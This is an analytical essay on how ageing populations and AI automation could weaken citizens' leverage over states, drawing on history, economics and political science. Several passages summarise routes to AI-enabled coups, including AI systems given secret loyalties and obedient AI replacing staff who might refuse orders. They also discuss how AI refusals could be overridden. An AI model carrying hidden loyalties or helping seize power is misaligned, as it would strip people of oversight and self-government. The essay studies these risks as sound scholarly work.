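Automating a job when its holder retires should provoke less anger than dismissing a worker, because the people who would have been hired usually don't know they missed out. But a union may still bargain for future recruits, as Hyundai's did.

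But someone else would have taken the job next. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, while new service jobs offset the loss. Existing factory workers tended to stay with their employers, often in new tasks. The burden fell mostly on young people entering the labour market, who found fewer factory jobs available.

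These young people may still react politically. Anelli and his colleagues assign the same exposure to automation to someone who never got a factory job as to someone who lost one, provided both were equally likely to have had that job before automation. The link between exposure and radical-right voting may therefore include both kinds of loss, but the study does not show whether their effects are equally strong.

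Labour shortages should soften the reaction to AI if young people can easily find other work that pays as well. The effect will be weaker if the vacancies are in nursing homes and the automated jobs were in offices. Concern has risen among young Americans, 73% of whom now expect AI to reduce jobs. This suggests that resistance could come from people at the start of their careers even if firms avoid layoffs.

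Those people would carry less weight in an ageing electorate. Under-30s make up about 14% of adults in Japan and 20% in the United States. If replacing workers with AI mainly keeps young people from getting their first jobs, and retired voters mainly notice that their services keep running, a government could have little electoral reason to slow it down. Ageing could therefore weaken resistance even though older people are no more favourable to AI than anyone else. But no poll or election has tested this directly, and retired voters' strong support for regulation could instead strengthen resistance.

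## Political theory: how needing people restrains those in power

Voters who seldom punish a government at elections can still restrain it, because it needs them to work, fight and pay tax. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need may do more than voting to make institutions serve people, and argue that AI could remove it. Their argument does not rely on ageing. It would apply sooner in an ageing country if that country handed work to AI sooner or with less protest, but that link is an inference.

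### From dependence to disempowerment

Governments and markets mostly give people what they want, but this isn't guaranteed. Voting and choosing what to buy are explicit checks. People also exert an implicit check, without deliberate effort, because institutions depend on them.

In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what ordinary people want because they have money to spend. If AI did most of the work and governments didn't redistribute the income, much of that money would go to the owners of AI, and companies would start making what the owners want instead.

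The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more inclusive because they depended on their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators, too, depend on people to staff the police.

AI could reduce this dependence in three areas. If AI produces most of the income that a state taxes, the state gains less from having productive citizens. If machines do the work of soldiers and police, a government has less reason to worry about antagonising the families and towns its forces come from, and fewer people can refuse an order. If AI drafts and interprets the law, officials and judges have less room to use their own judgement, and citizens may need an AI system's help to understand the rules.

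The most important step in the argument is that losing the implicit check could also weaken the explicit ones. Elections could continue as usual while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what existing laws mean. Voters would then choose between people who don't make the real decisions. Ignoring voters would also become less risky. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient officials. If AI does the work, generates the state's revenue and runs its offices, those risks shrink.

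This can happen without anyone planning it. States adopt AI to keep up with rivals and save money, and officials may like that software doesn't take bribes or build its own following. Fixing the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If a government taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people keep their incomes but come to depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on them.

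The weakest part of the argument is the claim that needing people makes rulers treat them well. Cotton planters in the American South badly needed workers, but used guards and threats to keep them. Need restrains the powerful only if people can withhold their work without being beaten or starved. Governments also have other reasons to look after people, since they pay pensions to millions who will never work again.

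### Oil states as a model for living on AI revenue

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument using rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or another resource. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A state with oil can do without the taxes, so it gains little by educating its people. AI that replaces workers could put any state in that position.

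*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If taxes on AI companies reach shares like these, that would be a sign, according to the paper, that the problem has arrived.

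Some governments that live on oil still look after their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share the money.

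Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people from a state run with AI. Surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, and a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop once the fear has gone. They put more faith in the example of Norway, which had a strong democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to prove much about institutions, which seems right. Norway also gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a democracy stops needing its taxpayers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, but they are only two countries, and political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy in general.

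AI's effects could be stronger than oil's because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. But they could also be weaker, because an oil state can sell to foreigners and ignore its own people's spending power, whereas many AI companies sell to firms whose customers are ordinary people. Most countries also have no leading AI company to tax, so a country like Italy could lose much of its income tax without gaining a source of revenue comparable to oil.

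### Seizing power with fewer helpers

The oil comparison describes a slow loss of influence, but AI could also help someone take power suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that seizing a state has always taken many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep services running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. A leader whose AI systems can do this work needs far fewer helpers.

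They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey that one person instead of the law.
- Someone who helps to build the systems gives them a secret loyalty, so that an army buys AI that appears to serve it but will obey somebody else.
- A few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

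Only the first of these clearly depends on replacing staff, so it is the one a labour shortage is most likely to affect. A general who asks for machines because recruits are scarce has a respectable reason and may well be sincere, but the machines would be just as useful to a less scrupulous successor.

AI might make some coups harder. Drago and Laine point out that although fewer people would have to go along with an order, software can also enforce who is allowed to give one. A colonel could find it very difficult to turn an army of drones against the president. But it could become easier for the president, who already has the right to command the drones, to abuse that power.

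These arguments are mostly about what could happen, and there is little basis for quantifying the risk. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very serious.

### How many refusals stop an order

An invented example shows how vacancies and AI change the refusal threshold, the share of human staff whose refusal stops an order. An agency has 1,000 posts and needs 700 of them working to carry out an order. The AI systems always obey, and each does the work of one person. If H people and M AI systems are at work, and the order needs K of them, then

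$$\text{refusal threshold} = \frac{H + M - K + 1}{H}$$

| Who fills the 1,000 posts | Refusals that stop the order | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 301 | 30% |
| 800 people, 200 posts vacant | 101 | 13% |
| 800 people, 200 AI systems | 301 | 38% |
| 500 people, 500 AI systems | 301 | 60% |
| 300 people, 700 AI systems | Not possible | – |

A staff shortage cuts the threshold from 30% to 13%, which makes the remaining staff more powerful. Filling the vacancies with AI raises the threshold to 38%, which leaves them weaker than when the agency was fully staffed. Most of that rise would also happen if the agency hired people, because the threshold would return to 30%. Only the remaining 8 points come from using AI instead of human recruits. With 500 AI systems, that difference grows to 30 points.

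A difference of a few percentage points can decide whether the order is carried out. Suppose each person has a 35% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. In the fully human agency, about 350 people refuse and the order almost certainly fails. If AI systems replace 200 of the staff, about 280 of the remaining 800 people refuse. That is too few to stop the order more than nine times in ten, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

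In reality, people watch what their colleagues do. Someone who thinks 60% of the staff would have to refuse for it to work may decide it isn't worth the risk, so a higher threshold could also reduce the number who refuse.

AI that helps staff without replacing them can have a similar effect. If better tools let 500 people do what used to take 700, then 501 of the 1,000 must refuse, and the threshold rises from 30% to 50%. The threshold stays at 30% only if the agency cuts its staff in proportion.

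The example ignores that some posts matter more than others. Ten technicians who keep the AI systems running might be able to stop an order that 500 clerks could not. A ruler who knows this will choose those ten carefully or automate their work next.

### Three routes from ageing to weaker checks

None of the arguments so far depends on an ageing population. Drago and Laine come closest to the subject when they warn in a footnote that the reserves of Social Security, the US public pension scheme, could run out in 2033, just as voters displaced by AI demand more support. The routes below combine these arguments with the evidence on ageing, and no study has tested any route as a whole.

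**Posts pass to AI as people retire.** Drago and Laine expect large companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, because that saves money without firing anyone. They think layoffs will come later, often during a recession. In an ageing workforce, retirement could replace many of those layoffs. Suppose the agency in the example lays no one off, but stops hiring and gives each post to AI when its holder leaves. If 4% of the remaining staff leave each year, the staff lose all power to block an order after about 30 years. If 6% leave each year, this takes about 20 years.

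A union could still object, as Hyundai's did, but there would be no dramatic event to protest against. The change would also be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will soon do. If a government wanted human tax inspectors again after 20 years without recruits, it would have to find teachers, and the country would have few young people to spare for the job.

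**More voters live on transfers.** Retired people cannot strike, and most receive more from the state than they pay in. The OECD projects that the share of South Koreans over 20 who are 65 or older will rise from 23% in 2024 to 46% in 2054. Some will still work, but nearly half of the adult population could have little economic leverage over the government, even before any jobs are lost to AI.

People who depend on the state have a strong reason to defend what it pays them, which weakens this route. Pensioners vote, and democratic governments find pensions very hard to cut. So as the retired population grows, people's power shifts from the implicit check, the state's need for them, to the explicit check of elections. The risk is that they would then rely almost entirely on elections and have little other leverage if a government stopped respecting the results.

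Retired voters may also shift from opposing AI to supporting it once its profits, rather than workers' wages, pay for their pensions. They would then have less interest in other people having well-paid jobs and more in AI companies' profits, even if those profits come from replacing workers such as their own grandchildren.

**Governments come to need AI profits to pay pensions.** This seems the most serious of the three, because ageing and AI both push in the same direction. Ageing raises spending on pensions and care, while automation reduces the wages that pay for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, and cite a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from them as a share of GDP:

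$$\text{maximum labour tax} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, 1 − α is the share that goes to workers, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the most a government can collect is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, 26% when they receive 30%, and about 10% when they receive 10%. Governments collect much less than the maximum, so they have some room to raise rates at first, but a country with many pensioners has less room than a young one.

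A government in that position has to tax AI, which gives AI companies power over it. If a few of them fund the nation's pensions, a minister will hesitate to fine one or switch off an unsafe system. Oil companies cannot move an oil field, but Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology firms can transfer their software and patents to affiliates in low-tax countries. The ageing country might then be unable to pay its pensions and still depend on the companies.

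Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that companies use to bill for AI models. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar spent on using a model. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, not where the company is based, so Italy could tax the use of an American model. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers. An insurer could therefore replace its claims handlers with AI without paying the tax on that use.

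The consumption tax would help with revenue, but it would only partly preserve people's leverage over the government. A government that taxes consumption still needs people to have money to spend, which gives it a reason to care about their incomes. But if most of that money comes from the state, the tax only recovers part of what the state paid out, so the state gains little by keeping people prosperous.

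### Votes, courts and the power of retired people

Retired people are a partial test of the theory. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them better than younger people who are out of work. They vote in large numbers, and courts protect their pensions and property. A theory that said only that states neglect people they don't need would be wrong about a large share of today's adults.

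But retired people live in a society that still needs most of its adults. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one and would otherwise have to support their own parents. Nurses and benefits staff would also strike or protest if a government abandoned the old. If nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position, nobody would have the leverage to protect them. So although today's pensions show that votes can protect people who don't work, votes might not be enough in a country where hardly anyone does.

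Courts have a similar weakness, because judges rely on other people to carry out their rulings. A government can ignore a judgement without persuading any officials to go along if the police, prison and tax systems take instructions only from it. This matters most where a leader already wants to escape the courts. In a country with independent courts and parties that accept defeat, AI in public offices might change very little for a long time.

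*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, adds that if people lose influence slowly, they will have time to respond, will understand the problem better once it starts, and could use AI to help solve it. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but it is less reassuring if AI replaces workers as they retire. The early signs would then be improvements, shorter queues and fewer vacancies, and a government might have few trained people left by the time anyone objected.

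### Who would own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects, more sharply, to the claim that everyone could lose power. It expects power to become concentrated among a small group instead. AI systems don't earn wages or own property by default, so if people stop earning wages, the income goes to people who own capital. Governments could tax any income that AI systems did earn. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have good reasons to avoid losing control, and honest AI advisers to warn them. The paper guesses that, if people have solved the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either concentrated power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

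For most people this is little comfort, because concentrated AI control would disempower them too. But it means the main danger to watch for would be a small group that no longer needs anyone else, and ordinary ownership of capital could protect against that.

Older people own more capital than the young, both directly and through pension funds, so an ageing country might spread the profits of AI quite widely. But many retired people own little besides a home and live on a public pension, and those with a private pension rarely decide how the fund votes its shares. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to new entrepreneurs. Shares provide an income as long as a government enforces the owner's rights, but owning them doesn't force the government to do so.

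### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The refusal example assumes that AI always obeys. If developers built it to refuse unlawful orders, the result would reverse. An AI system that refuses has the same effect as an empty post, so if the agency had 200 of them, only 101 of the 800 people would have to refuse. With 500 AI systems, the order would fail even if every human obeyed. Leaders also couldn't coerce the software by threatening its family or pension, as they can with people.

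This is probably the best answer to the argument, but it depends on who controls the software. Copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so a single change to their instructions could eliminate all 500 refusals. A leader could also change the law first, or divide an unlawful operation into small tasks that each look harmless. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits to find hidden loyalties and rules that stop AI from helping with coups. These safeguards work only if someone outside the leader's control can inspect the systems and block changes to them.

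Another difficulty is that AI agents are harder to hold responsible than police officers. A court can try an officer who carries out an unlawful order, and fear of a trial is one reason to refuse. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can split, merge and vanish, so it may be unclear which system did something and on whose behalf. They propose that AI agents act through a new kind of company with human owners, and that each of the company's legal actions carry a digital certificate that a court can trace. They designed this for an economy full of AI agents. It could also help a court find out who was responsible for the actions of an AI police force, but only if the government hadn't taken control of the court.

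### Whether losing relative power is bad

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats still lived well and most other people became better off. Humans could likewise hold a shrinking share of power in a growing economy and live better than they do now. Barnett compares humans in that position to retired people, who live comfortably on savings, investments and state support. Each person is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet the law protects them. Barnett adds that AI systems may themselves deserve moral consideration, so a future in which they pursue their own goals could be a good one.

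Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They regard even the relative kind as a great loss, because people could no longer decide what the economy is for. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is closer to Barnett, and suggests that giving decisions to well-designed AI could be better than leaving them to selfish and badly informed humans.

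The two sides disagree partly over values and partly over the factual question of whether legal protection lasts once the people it protects have no power. The law protects a weak individual today partly because everyone else is also weak alone and wants the same protection. Someone who commands an obedient AI police force does not share that interest. The aristocrats in Barnett's comparison also kept their land, their education and, for a long time, a house of parliament. Drago and Laine doubt that any arrangement in which people have no power will be stable in the long run.

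Barnett's argument cannot rest on wages, either. Drago and Laine quote Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045. If that happened, people would depend on property and public support. A retired couple with a large portfolio could do well, while a 25-year-old with no savings would need generous public support for the next 60 years.

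## Historical and cross-country evidence: scarce workers, old populations and political power

If people have power because rulers and employers need them, they should gain power when workers become scarce. They did in much of western Europe after the Black Death and, less certainly, in Sweden when a quarter of the population emigrated. But in eastern Europe, landlords responded to scarcity by forcing peasants to do more unpaid work. Unlike plague and emigration, ageing also leaves a country with fewer young people, who often lead protests.

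### Serfdom after the Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1346 to 1353. Many peasants were serfs, who owed their lord unpaid work and could not leave without permission. After the plague, there were too few people to farm the land. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law. An ordinance in 1349 and a statute in 1351 capped pay at pre-plague levels and punished workers who took more. The laws slowed the rise in wages but could not stop it, because landlords were competing for the same workers. By the mid-15th century English labourers earned roughly twice as much in real terms as before the plague, and by about 1500 serfdom had nearly disappeared in England.

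In eastern Europe, serfdom became harsher over the following centuries. In 1496 Poland restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and in 1649 Russia abolished that right. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that populations had fallen in both halves of the continent, so a scarcity of workers alone cannot explain why peasants became freer in the west and less free in the east.

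The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of workers makes landlords want serfs. Where anyone can get land, a free peasant would rather farm it than work for somebody else. A country can therefore have any two of free land, free peasants and landlords who live off other people's work, but not all three. Domar expected "to find a positive statistical correlation between free land and serfdom" (quoted in Acemoglu 2020, *Political Economy Lecture 3*). He added that landlords needed a government willing to enforce serfdom.

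### When scarcity leads to more coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer in the model decides how much to spend on coercion, which can mean armed guards, confiscating workers' identity papers or influencing the courts. A worker who turns the job down receives

$$\bar{u} - g$$

where ū is what the worker could get elsewhere and g is the harm that the employer can do first. Raising g makes it worse to refuse, so the worker accepts lower pay. How far coercion is worth its cost depends on the gap

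$$P x - \bar{u}$$

where P is the price of the product and x is how much a worker produces when the work goes well. Scarcity raises both parts of this gap. With fewer farm workers there is less grain, so its price goes up and each worker becomes more valuable to the landlord. But towns and other employers also offer more, so workers have better alternatives. Coercion increases only if the price effect is the larger of the two.

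The figures below are invented, in coins per month.

| | Value of a worker's grain | Best alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| West, after the plague | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| East, after the plague | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the gap may have widened in the east because Western European demand kept the price of eastern grain high, and because eastern towns were too few and too weak to offer many peasants an escape.

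In the model, good alternatives protect workers from coercion, even though an employer might use more force to keep workers who could leave. Employers pay workers for good results, and coercion lets them pay less. This saves the most money when workers try hard and good results are frequent. Workers with good alternatives cost more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and gains less from coercing them.

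Scarcity helps workers only if they are free to leave their employer. Forced labour is illegal in today's ageing democracies, but milder limits on workers' alternatives still exist. A foreign carer whose visa depends on one employer, for example, is in a weak bargaining position even if every nursing home in the country is short of staff.

A machine that can do the work changes both parts of the gap. The landlord needs each worker less, but so do the other employers who might have offered a better job. Medieval lords needed their serfs alive and on the land, but if a machine does all of the work for less than it costs to feed a person, the landlord has no reason either to coerce workers or to bargain with them. Something like this happened in the Scottish Highlands in the 18th and 19th centuries, when landlords found that sheep paid better than tenants and evicted thousands of families.

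### Plague and forced labour in Estonia

*Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) tests Domar's idea on three later plagues in Estonia, where German-speaking nobles owned most of the land and Estonian serfs farmed it. The worst, in 1710–12, killed about 57% of the population. Deaths ranged from nobody on some manors to everyone on others, and soil, roads and earlier labour demands do not explain which manors in a county lost more people.

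Estonia has unusually good records of forced labour. Written contracts set the number of days a week each household had to work for its lord, in proportion to its land. In 1732 the average was 27 days of work a week per haken, a unit of about six hectares. A typical household farmed a quarter to half of a haken, so its members together owed 7 to 14 days a week.

Manors that lost more people demanded more work from the survivors. For the 1710–12 plague, a population loss one standard deviation larger was associated with about two extra days of work per haken, or 8%. When Raster used recorded plague deaths as an instrumental variable for the fall in population, the estimated increase was about five days, or 20%, though with a wide margin of error. For the two earlier plagues, a similar comparison gives increases of only 2% to 3%. The effect was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives.

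Estonian lords had closed off most of those alternatives. They controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways, and serfs were easy to recognise because they spoke a different language. After the abolition of serfdom in 1816–19, peasants could move legally, but many still owed labour for their land. Those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.3 fewer days a week per haken. They had evidently wanted easier terms before, but the law had stopped them from leaving.

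Raster's study is good evidence that a shortage of workers can make powerful people treat them worse. However, it covers workers who could not vote and whose lords were also their judges. In an ageing country, the result is most relevant to workers with few legal rights. It also suggests a risk in autocracies, where a government short of workers can rewrite the rules on leaving a job.

### Swedish emigration: more machines and stronger unions

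About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Researchers have studied how this emigration affected both technology and politics, which makes Sweden the closest historical test of the two claims about ageing.

Places that people want to leave usually differ from places where they stay. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, therefore looked for a cause of emigration that had nothing to do with local politics. Severe frosts ruined harvests in the 1860s and set off the first wave. Almost everyone left through Gothenburg or Malmö, so a hungry family near one of these ports could leave more cheaply than one far away. The study predicts emigration from the combination of the two:

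$$\text{emigration} = \gamma\,(\text{frost} \times \text{closeness to port}) + a\,\text{frost} + b\,\text{closeness} + \text{controls}$$

Only the first term serves as the instrument. Frost might have changed local politics by making people poor, and closeness to a port might have done so through trade, so the study adjusts for each separately. The early departures mattered for decades because emigrants sent letters and prepaid tickets home. About half of later emigrants travelled on such tickets.

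*Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) applied the same method to patents and machinery in about 2,400 municipalities. The table combines the main results of the two studies.

| Change in emigration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more | Patents, 1867–1914 | About 6% more |
| 10% more | Share taking part in the 1909 general strike | +0.32 percentage points |
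| 10% more | Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–21 (average 24%) | +1.2 points |
| 10% more | Voter turnout, 1911–21 (average 60%) | +0.8 points |
| Twice as much | Membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–20 | +2.3 points |
| Twice as much | Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | Up by about 40% of the average |

Farms in high-emigration areas used fewer unskilled workers per draft animal. They also used more horses, which pulled the new mowing and harvesting machines. Factories there used more machine power per unit of output. Andersson and colleagues think the most likely reason is that emigration made labour expensive. Wages did rise faster in counties with more emigration, but wage data exist for only about two dozen counties.

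Employers often dismissed and evicted union members. Karadja and Prawitz argue that emigration helped the labour movement because workers who could leave had less to fear. In Ljusne, where one employer owned all the buildings, more than a hundred workers left for America in 1906 after a clash over political organising. The news spread across the country and damaged the owner's reputation. Emigration could instead have weakened the movement by removing its boldest members.

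Landowners and politicians worried about losing farmhands and conscripts. Some proposed giving poor farmers small plots of land so that they would stay. In a 1904 debate, the minister of agriculture openly discussed whether the plots should be too small to live on, so that their owners would still have to work for others. One would expect this tactic from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because it keeps workers in the country without giving them a good alternative to employment. But in 1913 a public commission recommended better conditions for ordinary people and no restrictions on leaving.

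The places that sent more people to America did not end up with smaller populations, because fewer of their residents moved elsewhere in Sweden and those who stayed had more children. Karadja and Prawitz therefore think that the option of leaving mattered more for politics than a lasting shortage of workers did. Ageing does not by itself give workers that option. If every hospital is short of staff, a nurse can threaten to move to another one, but only while other hospitals still want nurses.

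New machines and stronger unions also went together in Sweden because workers were still needed. Harvesters replaced people on farms, but sawmills and ironworks needed more workers. The number of manual workers outside farming rose in high-emigration areas, and these workers were much easier to organise than farmhands. AI would have a similar effect only if the people it replaced could move to work it can't do.

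### Doubts about the Swedish results

Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, disputes the political findings and reports no relationship between emigration and politics after correcting the analysis. Pettersson-Lidbom had objected in an earlier draft that about 30% of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, replied that two tests showed no bias from missing emigrants and that the results held when they changed the controls in several ways.

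That reply predates the published version of the criticism. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), the results do not hold up with more suitable control variables, a better measure of emigration, or a valid way of calculating the margin of error.

The weather data illustrate the last of these objections. The study covers about 2,400 municipalities, but there were only 32 weather stations in the years of the frosts. Dozens of neighbouring municipalities therefore share the same frost reading, and treating them as independent evidence makes an estimate look more precise than it is. The study of patents relies on the same frosts and ports, so it may have the same weakness, although the criticism was of the findings on politics.

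The Swedish evidence is therefore suggestive at best. American farms also mechanised after losing workers, which supports the finding on machinery, but the finding on politics has no comparable second case.

### Young populations and democracy

Countries with young populations are less likely to be democracies, and less likely to remain democracies if they become one. The political demographer Richard Cincotta compared countries' age structures with ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that classifies countries as free, partly free or not free. In *Half a Chance*, published in 2008, Cincotta found that a country has about an even chance of being free once people aged 15 to 29 fall to roughly 40% of the working-age population. Later versions use the median age, m:

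$$\Pr(\text{free}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(m - m_0)}}$$

Here m₀ is the median age at which the chance is one half, about 30, and k is how steeply the chance rises with median age. Many countries that became free at a younger median age later lost that status.

Using data from the early 1970s to 2009, Hannes Weber (2013) found in *Demography and Democracy* that democracies were more likely to become dictatorships when young men made up a larger share of the population. The result held after adjusting for other influences, including economic development.

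In 2008 Cincotta also forecast that a liberal democracy was likely to appear on the North African coast, where there were none at the time. Tunisia had a revolution in 2011, and Freedom House rated it free from 2014. But an older population evidently does not guarantee that democracy lasts. Tunisia lost the rating after its president suspended parliament in 2021, when its median age was above 30. Hungary lost its free rating in 2019 with a median age above 40.

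Age may not be the cause. Countries age as they get richer, more girls go to school and fewer children die, and all of these changes could help democracy too. The pattern also comes mainly from comparing very young countries with middle-aged ones. It is weak evidence about what happens when the median age rises from 45 to 55, because no country has reached 55 yet.

Martin Mühleisen, a former IMF official, argues in the Atlantic Council's *As democracies grow old, it becomes harder to adopt sound economic policies* that in democracies with ageing populations, spending on pensions and care leaves governments with less money for the young and makes politics more divided. He cites research on 29 democracies that found a consistent bias towards the elderly in government policy, and describes some young South Koreans as disillusioned with democracy and more open to a strongman. These links are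 plausible, but he does not test whether ageing causes democracies to fail.

### Young people and mass protest

Young countries are less stable partly because young people are more likely to rebel. *A Clash of Generations?* (Henrik Urdal, 2006) found that between 1950 and 2000, each extra percentage point in the share of adults aged 15 to 24 went with a rise of about 4% in the risk of armed conflict within a country. *Fight the Youth* (Ragnhild Nordås and Christian Davenport, 2013) found that governments with large youth populations were more repressive, even after accounting for the amount of protest. An ageing dictatorship might therefore become less violent but remain a dictatorship.

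Peaceful protest depends less on the young than armed revolt does. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns against governments or occupying forces between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The non-violent campaigns attracted far more people, partly because the old and the frail can join a march or a boycott but not a guerrilla army. Soldiers and police were also more likely to change sides when crowds were large and varied, since some had relatives among the protesters.

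Even revolutions that look youthful can depend on older people. *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur, 2015) used surveys taken after the Arab uprisings and found that participants in Tunisia were mostly young, while those in Egypt were more often middle-aged, with middle-class jobs.

Protests led by people in their teens and twenties helped bring down several governments in 2025. The median ages in the table are approximate.

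| Country | Median age | What set off the protests | How the government fell | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 25 | A ban on 26 social media platforms, and corruption | The prime minister resigned in September, a day after police killed 19 protesters | A former chief justice led an interim government |
| Madagascar | 19 | Water and power cuts | An elite army unit joined the protesters in October and the president fled | A colonel took power |
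| Bulgaria | 45 | A budget that raised contributions, and corruption | The government resigned in December before a vote of no confidence | An early election |

Nepal and Madagascar fit the idea that young populations are harder to govern. Madagascar also shows why being harder to govern does not necessarily help democracy. The protest there succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot, and one of their officers then became the ruler.

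Bulgaria has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet young protesters drew large crowds and won. Governments there can lose their majority in parliament and have to face an election. In Belarus, where the median age is about 40, hundreds of thousands of people marched against a disputed election result in 2020, but the security forces stayed loyal and the president remained in office. The outcomes differed more because of courts, parliament and police than because of age.

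### Why ageing may also help autocrats

If having fewer young people makes governments more stable, it should do so for good and bad governments alike. A democracy may become less likely to collapse into violence or a coup, while an autocracy may face fewer mass protests, need less force and last longer.

Cincotta's exceptions support the same conclusion. China, Russia and Cuba are old enough to be likely democracies under the median-age formula. Cincotta attributes such cases to strong single parties or dominant leaders who can resist the usual pressure for change. But few autocracies have had old populations, and most of those became old only recently, so it is too early to say whether ageing itself keeps their governments in power. These governments also had other advantages, such as oil revenue in Russia and rapid economic growth in China.

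Automation could strengthen this effect in an autocracy, because a ruler with few young people to fear would also depend less on a shrinking supply of workers and officials. In *Global Aging in the Process of the World Order Transformations*, Grinin (2025) imagines a future state with far fewer officials and more political control, which he calls "democratic authoritarianism". He gives no data to support this forecast, and says that researchers have neglected the political effects of ageing.

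Stability may have a downside in democracies too, if young people who can't find work become too few to win elections or street protests. No study has tested whether this happens.

### What oil revenue does to accountability

The comparison between AI and oil rests on the idea that governments become less accountable when they don't need to tax their people. Michael Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income, religion and region. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: oil governments could keep taxes low and spend generously, they could afford larger security forces, and oil wealth did less than other kinds of growth to move people into modern jobs, where they might organise.

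Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Oil countries may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil, which a comparison between countries can't rule out. So they followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general it did not, and some of their results suggested a small benefit to democracy.

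The disagreement depends partly on the period. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely after about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil industry in poor countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and received the money themselves. On this account, oil's effect on democracy depends on how much of the revenue reaches the ruler, not on how much oil is in the ground.

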